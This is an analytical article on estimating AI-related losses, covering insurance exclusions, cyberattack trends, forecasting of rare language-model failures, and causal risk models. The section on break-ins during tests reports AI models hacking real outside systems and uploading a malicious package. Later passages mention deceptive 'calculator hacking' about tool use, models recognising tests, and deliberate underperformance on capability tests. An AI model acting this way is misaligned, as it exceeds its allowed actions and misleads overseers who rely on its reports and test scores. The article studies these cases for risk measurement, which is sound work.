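The scale is ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 but not by any fixed amount. Fitting a tail requires amounts, because the generalised Pareto formula uses the distance between a loss and a threshold in deaths or dollars. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that 1,166 of the tracker's 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1 for direct financial harm, while only ten have a 5.

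Suppose an analyst fitted a power law to these ratings, treating every incident as at least a 1. If losses rated 5 start at 100 times the smallest loss rated 1, the tail exponent α is about 1.1 and the mean is finite. If they start at 10,000 times that loss, α is about 0.54 and the mean is infinite. The ratings fit both assumptions equally well, so the result would depend on the analyst's guess about how large a loss a 5 represents.

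The scale also stops at 5. A 2018 case that harmed airline passengers and crew received a 4 for direct physical harm, so an accident that killed a thousand people and one that killed a million could both receive a 5.

Giudici and colleagues measure how unevenly the incidents in each category fall across the five levels above zero. They use a version of the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, that does not treat the ratings as amounts. Geometric shapes called Lorenz zonoids extend this idea to several sets of ratings at once. Environmental harm had the highest index, 0.461, followed by infrastructure, property and physical harm. Malicious content had the lowest, 0.359. The researchers suggest that the categories with the highest indices may deserve closer examination.

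Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not imply greater severity. Under the study's formula, a category in which every incident had the same rating would score 0.462, whether that rating was 1 or 5. Environmental harm comes so close to that score because nearly all its ratings are low. On a separate measure of how far the direct ratings lean towards the severe end, malicious content came first and environmental harm last.

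### The criteria that generative AI fails

Insurers need losses expressed in money because they pay claims in money. In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI. It found that generative AI fails three of the criteria outright: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what clients and insurers know.

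*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this result inconsistently. Its detailed discussion lists the same three failures, five criteria under strain and one that poses little difficulty. But its key judgements put all six remaining criteria at risk, and list loss frequency as a failure instead of the average loss. The Geneva Association's own summary lists the average loss among the failures. The association considers frequency hard to estimate today, because insurers have few past claims and the uses of AI vary so much, but it expects enough losses for an estimate in the medium term. It also calls its ratings subjective.

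The average loss is hard to estimate because known losses vary enormously in size. CSIS cites a loss of 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI company Anthropic. The settlement makes up 98% of the three combined, much as a few events dominate the records of wars and epidemics. A curve fitted to these cases would be meaningless, because CSIS picked them as illustrations and a copyright dispute has little in common with a fraud.

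An insurer cannot easily see which models a client uses or whether anyone checks their output. Clients may become careless once they have cover, and those with the riskiest uses are the most eager to buy it. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a reinsurance broker's related complaint that published test scores show what a model can do, but insurers need to know how often it fails and whether many clients' models would fail together.

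Such joint failures make the maximum possible loss so hard to limit. Thousands of companies use the same few models for hiring, lending and medical work. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 of these companies, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and almost never more than 140. If all failures come from a fault in one shared model, the average is still 100, but each year there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000. The insurer would have a 90% chance of seeing no claims in its first ten years. With cover of $25 million per client, a year with 10,000 claims could cost it $250 billion.

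Shared technology has already caused correlated losses. Rosanes cites industry estimates that an outage at one major technology provider in November 2025 caused $5 billion to $15 billion in losses.

### Exclusions and the cover still on sale

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI-related damage from ordinary business policies. According to CSIS, which cites the news site The Information, US state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests for such exclusions by large insurers' subsidiaries. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Some of the wording is very broad, such as the insurer W.R. Berkley's proposal to bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Approval doesn't require an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG, another large insurer, has said it has no current plans to use its own.

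Specialist insurers still sell cover for AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. About 53% of these positions offered cover, 20% were exclusions, and the rest were unclear. The 53% figure is an upper limit, because the paper relied on marketing material and other public documents, not on signed contracts.

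The cover insurers offer is small compared with the largest losses. Specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its settlement.

Insurers are most comfortable where they can measure how often a model fails and cap what they owe. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its experts examine each model, and the price depends on the model's error rate.

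Leung and colleagues conclude that false output and gradual loss of accuracy meet all the usual criteria for insurance. This seems to contradict the Geneva Association because they assessed one danger at a time, whereas the association assessed generative AI as a whole. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses when a shared model fails for many clients at once.

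### What a refusal to insure reveals

Exclusions are weaker evidence of potential catastrophe than they can seem, even though insurers have money at stake. An insurer that cannot calculate a price may withdraw coverage whether the risk is moderate or enormous. Leung and colleagues call exclusion "a market response, not an insurability finding". Insurers removed cyberattacks from many ordinary policies more than a decade ago, then built a separate market for them.

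A loss can also ruin insurers without threatening civilisation. The $250 billion in the example above is less than 1% of what the American economy produces in a year. At the other extreme, human extinction would leave nobody to file a claim, so insurers have no reason to charge for it, and their prices contain no information about it.

The exclusions are better evidence against complacency. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 business customers, more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The association advises caution about the second figure, but demand clearly exists. An insurer confident that past losses limit future ones could profit by selling generous cover, but few insurers are doing so.

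Claims data may never describe the largest losses. If a client with $50 million of cover loses $5 billion, the insurer records a claim of $50 million. The insurer pays nothing for losses the policy excludes. An analyst who fitted a curve to these claims could mistake the policy limits for a limit on the harm. The Geneva Association recommends simulating losses while data are scarce, as many insurers began doing for storms after Hurricane Andrew.

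### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

Cyberattacks offer a test of whether losses involving AI come from a stable process, because Japan's privacy regulator counts reports of unauthorised access to personal data. The figures in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) imply these daily rates:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
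| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

At the rate from April to August, about 100 reports would have come in over 16 days, so chance cannot explain the actual total of 830. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that AI tools powered many of the attacks. An insurer that had based its prices on data from the year to March would have underestimated the rate in October by a factor of about 15.

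Break-ins may have risen less than reports did. News of attacks prompts companies to check their systems, and one break-in at a shared contractor can lead many of its clients to report a leak. Nippon.com reported a surge in such breaches in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). To the extent that shared contractors explain the rise, the losses are correlated, and there were fewer independent events than the table suggests.

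Attacks can become more frequent without each one becoming more harmful. Between April and mid-October, six of the 2,094 incidents (0.3%) each exposed data on more than 10 million people. Together, these six account for at least 23% of the 260 million people affected, a total that counts some people more than once. The distribution of leak sizes has a heavy tail, but Xinhua does not date the six largest leaks, so its figures cannot show whether leaks grew larger in October.

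More attacks make the largest one likely to be larger, even if the distribution of sizes stays the same. With α = 1, eight times as many leaks make the typical largest leak eight times as large. Japan's population limits this growth for leaks of residents' data, because it is only about twelve times the 10 million mark. Financial losses have no such obvious limit.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw a change in the frequency of attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the agency's warning on 3 November, when software companies were finding far more flaws in their products but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September.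 The NCSC added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the attackers' tools gave them no new capability.

The lack of new techniques is some evidence that the worst possible attack has not changed, but familiar techniques can do more damage when attackers work faster. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. Unless defenders also speed up, very large losses would become much more common, as with the forest fire that doubled in size every half-hour. AI also helps companies find and repair flaws faster, which would make such losses less common, and we cannot tell from counts of attacks which effect is larger.

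### Break-ins during tests

A near miss is an event that could have caused a much larger loss than it did. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

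Meta confirmed a similar failure, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These cases show how a clean record can mislead. A model in a sealed test cannot reach a real company, however recklessly it behaves. Thousands of sealed tests without a break-in would therefore give no evidence of what the model would do with a live connection. An upper bound on risk calculated from zero observed events should include only trials in which the event could have happened.

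The same problem makes it hard to turn the four cases into a rate. Four cases in 40 test runs with an accidental connection would be a rate of 10%, but four in 40,000 would be 0.01%. Either rate would apply only to similar tests, because most users do not ask a model to hack anything.

Near misses also show how safeguards perform. In these cases, both the barrier around the test and the model's caution about real targets failed. As with false nuclear alarms, the danger depends largely on whether the remaining safeguards would have held. If there were one break-in a year, each with a 1% chance of getting past the remaining safeguards, a severe loss would happen about once a century. If models become better at evading defences, that 1% can rise while the number of near misses stays the same.

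Some near misses probably go unnoticed. In July 2026 another Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026).

CSIS proposes a US government database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. The database could help bound how often such break-ins happen if developers also reported how many test runs had a live connection. Bounding the worst loss would require evidence about what stopped each break-in and whether the same safeguards would stop a more capable model.

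## Bounding AI losses from tests and causal models

Developers can test an AI model thousands of times before anyone uses it, so tests can supply some of the data that the short record of AI losses lacks. Analysts can also divide a possible loss into its causes and estimate each one separately, as insurers do when they simulate hurricanes.

### Forecasting a model's worst answer

A test of 1,000 queries (messages to a model) will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million queries. Popular models receive billions of queries a day, so such a failure would soon occur in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast these failures from tests with far fewer queries than a model receives in use.

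Jones and colleagues' method relies on variation in a language model's answers to the same query. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's **elicitation probability**. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate it directly from the model, even if the sentence never appears during the test. The test therefore measures how close each query came to causing a failure.

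The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ (psi) = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate the share of queries that would exceed it.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with the form ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert that score back to a probability.

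A straight line here means that the scores have an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 in the generalised Pareto formula. For example, the worst query in 100 might have an elicitation probability of one in 100 million, and the worst in 1,000 a probability of one in 10,000. The number of zeros halves from eight to four, and on a straight line it halves again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a 1% chance of producing the harmful answer, the worst in 100,000 a 10% chance, and the worst in a million a 32% chance.

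Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 AI-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

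The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so the 28% outside the tenfold range must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries, because the curve relied on ordinary queries to predict the worst ones.

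Small risks can also add up over many queries. If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries. When they started from 1,000 queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

### Why such forecasts work and what breaks them

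These forecasts have an advantage over curves fitted to wars or epidemics because researchers can check them. The model stays the same throughout the experiment, and all the queries come from one known source. Researchers can generate another 90,000 queries to see whether the line continues.

A change to the model removes this advantage, because the new version has its own elicitation probabilities. A change in the queries also removes it. Jones and colleagues assumed users would send the same mix of queries as in the test, but someone who wants dangerous instructions will usually reword a request the model has refused.

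A test can also miss a rare kind of query even when the source of queries stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user messages that a public data set marks as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low for a group of 2,050, which is only about eight times as many messages.

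Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error for the highest score into three main parts:

forecast − outcome ≈ *T* + *C* − *G*

*T* is noise from fitting a line to a few points, and with ten points it tends to make the forecast too high. *C* comes from curvature in the tail. When the tail is heavier than the line implies, *C* is negative and the forecast is too low. *G* is the error from a dangerous kind of query that appears in use but not in the test.

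A better curve cannot remove *G* if ordinary queries reveal little about the kind missing from the test. For example, if one query in 5,000 belongs to a new type of attack, a test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such attacks, while 100,000 queries in use would include about twenty.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained the model to make its worst failures easier to predict. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. Retraining cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold, compared with less than sixfold for training the model only to leak less. They also checked that the model had not merely learned to leak the password later in its reply. But they tested only the kinds of attack they had used in training, so attacks nobody has thought of remain a problem.

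*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more reliable forecasts, but from a much easier test. It took 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. Almost every request in the second group therefore also appeared in the first, in different words. The experiment shows that the method can handle new wording, but provides little evidence about how well it works on new kinds of request.

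Estimates for one model or group of users may also be wrong for another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often queries make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The probabilities varied substantially across twelve models and across sources of queries.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

A new model has no track record, so developers have to use the record of the model it replaces. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this. OpenAI takes real conversations with the old model, removes the old model's last reply from each, and has the new model answer instead. It then counts how often the new model misbehaves.

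Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared such forecasts with what happened after release. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about tool use. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

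Simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation helped most when the previous model's rate was a poor guide. It came closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but it labelled nearly all conventional safety tests as tests.

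Old conversations are still a poor guide if people use a more capable model for new purposes. Williams and colleagues do not claim that their results would survive a sudden jump in what models can do. The method also misses very rare failures. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10 million. If a million conversations contain no failures, the 3/*n* rule limits the failure rate to three in a million, or 3,000 in a billion conversations.

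None of these tests measures a loss. Someone who knows that one answer in 100,000 contains dangerous instructions still does not know how many people could follow them or how much harm those people would do.

### From attackers to damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, connect what a model can do to the harm that might follow. For deliberate misuse, they multiply four inputs:

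yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to cyberattacks in six steps:

1. They chose nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. These ranged from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a powerful state.
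2. They divided each attack into stages that must all succeed, such as entering a network and then spreading through it. The chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage.
3. They estimated every input for a world without useful AI, from past attack rates, case studies and expert review.
4. They chose two tests of AI hacking ability. Cybench contains 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws.
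5. They asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, and a language model playing five experts did it for all nine. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range.
6. They fitted a curve to each range, drew values from the curves many times and multiplied them to get a distribution of expected yearly losses.

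The following example uses invented numbers for ransomware, a type of attack in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment:

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Past data available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 75 | Sparse, because criminals hide their organisations |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 | Sparse, especially for failed attempts |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | Rarely published for each stage |
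| Damage per success | $2 million | $3 million | Reports from victims who detected the attack and disclosed it |
| Expected yearly loss | $200 million | $1.35 billion | |

The 5% chance of success might be the product of a 50% chance of entering the network, a 40% chance of spreading through it and a 25% chance of locking the important files. If AI raises the chance of spreading to 50% and the chance of locking the files to 40%, the chance of success doubles to 10%. The expected loss grows almost sevenfold, even though no single input more than doubles.

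Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about four. If all four are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 16.

The method therefore starts from past losses and relies on judgement to estimate most of AI's effect. Experts may choose a highest plausible value for damage that exceeds any past loss, so the method does not cap damage at the largest past loss. But the curve that Murray and colleagues fit to damage always has an upper end, which depends on the experts' answers rather than on any physical limit.

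A more serious problem is that the experts estimate only the average damage per successful attack. In the example, 450 successful attacks a year would cost $1.35 billion whether each cost $3 million or 449 cost $1 million each and one cost $901 million. The simulation varies the average to reflect the experts' uncertainty, but it does not draw a separate loss for each attack, so it cannot show how bad the worst attack or the worst year might be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate the total risk when losses have a heavy tail, and they recommend modelling the tail separately.

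The width of an expert's range can matter as much as the best guess. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss fell when attackers gained the best AI of the time. The simulated experts had said that AI would help little or get in the way, but they had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the estimates without AI, which removed many of the high values. If a loss is equally likely to be $1 million, $2 million or $30 million, the average is $11 million. Replacing the $30 million with $3 million lowers the average to $2 million without changing the middle value.

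Human and simulated experts also disagreed. In the one scenario that both assessed, the human estimates of AI's effect on the total loss were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models are more useful for comparing inputs, for example to find the stage of an attack where better defences would prevent the most damage.

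### Harms that nobody has listed

A causal model covers only the scenarios its builders include. Murray and colleagues favoured kinds of attack that were already common, which they considered reasonable for a one-year forecast. They accept that this could miss a new combination, such as an AI agent using a self-spreading program to attack self-driving cars.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to look for such harms. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Estimates based on past losses include only the first kind. The paper uses the term "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet, for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

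The proposed remedy is for one team to write detailed scenarios and a second team of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the teams repeat the process.

The American government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specified the time, the wind and the area of contamination. No attack like it had happened, but insurers could list the buildings and workers they covered in that area.

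Carpenter and colleagues argue that the writers and underwriters should be independent. Underwriters have less reason than the writers to favour a vivid story and can reject a frightening scenario, so the process can lower an estimate as well as raise it.

Imagined events can add more to an expected loss than recorded ones. If an insurer's records contain ten losses a year of $10 million each, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Adding twenty independent scenarios, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year and a cost of $50 billion, would add $1 billion a year, ten times the figure from the records. There would be an 82% chance that none of the twenty happened in the next decade, so the records alone could look adequate for years.

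Every further scenario adds to the expected loss, so a list of scenarios cannot give an upper bound unless something shows that the list is nearly complete. The result also depends on twenty guessed probabilities of one in 1,000, which no underwriter could check against claims. For Atlanta, the insurers had to estimate only the cost of a given attack, which is much easier than estimating its probability.

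Underwriters' estimates for AI can also go out of date. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a study by the research organisation RAND in which teams planned a biological attack, some with the help of a language model. The model made little difference, but Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier plan.

### How long an estimate lasts

Insurers can use a century of weather records because hurricanes change slowly, but AI changes much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks.

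At that pace, the length grows about tenfold in a year. Murray and colleagues estimate losses over one year, so the AI available to attackers could change greatly within a single forecast period. Their figures for current AI used the best test scores available in October 2025. By December 2026, fourteen months later, the length would have grown about fifteenfold at METR's rate.

Losses won't necessarily grow fifteenfold, because the ability to complete longer tasks might help attackers a lot with one stage of an attack and hardly at all with another, and defenders use AI too. But an analyst who thinks a doubling would change the answer should review the estimate every three or four months. The human experts' part of the process alone takes weeks or months per scenario.

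To address this problem, Murray and colleagues had experts estimate the effect of AI at several levels of ability, including one at which AI solves every task in the chosen tests. When a better model appears, an analyst can look up the estimate for its score. This works only until models reach the maximum score, after which an analyst cannot tell from the score whether a new model is slightly better or far better.

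Abilities can also appear suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The newer models faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the result does not show that they could break into any real company.

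An upper bound based on zero observed successes can quickly become outdated. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on its success rate. That bound applies only to the model tested, and its successor might succeed every time. A developer relying on the old result needs evidence that the new model still lacks an ability the task requires.

Such rapid change also makes it harder for experts to agree on methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the speed of technological change.

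### False precision and assumptions that people can check

Critics of numerical AI risk estimates, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, object that a figure can make a guess look like a measurement. The cyber models are open to this objection, because a forecast of $1.35 billion looks measured even if it rests on nine experts' opinions about attacks that have not happened. Banks' estimates of the thousand-year loss had the same fault, and regulators eventually abandoned those estimates.

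Murray and colleagues reply that vague words are worse. Two experts can agree that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime while one expects a rise of 20% and the other a tenfold rise. Writing down a number for each input lets them find where they disagree. Researchers can also check numbers against later losses. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses barely change, the modelers have to find the mistake.

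The reply is convincing for common events. Security companies see many ransomware attacks, and one of the cyber models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Companies could check this prediction within a year or two. However, Murray and colleagues warn that it would be hard to identify the cause while AI and criminal tactics are both changing. OpenAI's forecasts are easier to check because the company can repeat its measurements after release.

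The reply is much weaker for a catastrophe that might happen once in a thousand years, because no one will observe enough cases to correct the estimate. A decade without a catastrophe has a probability of about 99% at that rate and 99.9% at a rate ten times lower, so such a decade is little help in telling the two rates apart. People can still check parts of the model, for example by testing whether AI helps volunteers complete one stage of an attack, but they cannot check its estimate of the damage from an event unlike any on record, which may be the most important input.

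Some assumptions also affect every part of a model. The cyber estimates assume that test scores reflect what an AI can do. If testers fail to bring out its full ability, or the AI deliberately performs badly, every estimate based on its score will probably be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would affect the result more than any other input. Asking more experts about each stage of an attack would not reduce that uncertainty.

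Modellers can avoid much false precision by publishing the range alongside the average and stating which inputs come from data. A bound based on tests or a causal model applies to particular AI systems, users and safeguards, so modellers should also state the test score or change in use beyond which nobody should rely on it.
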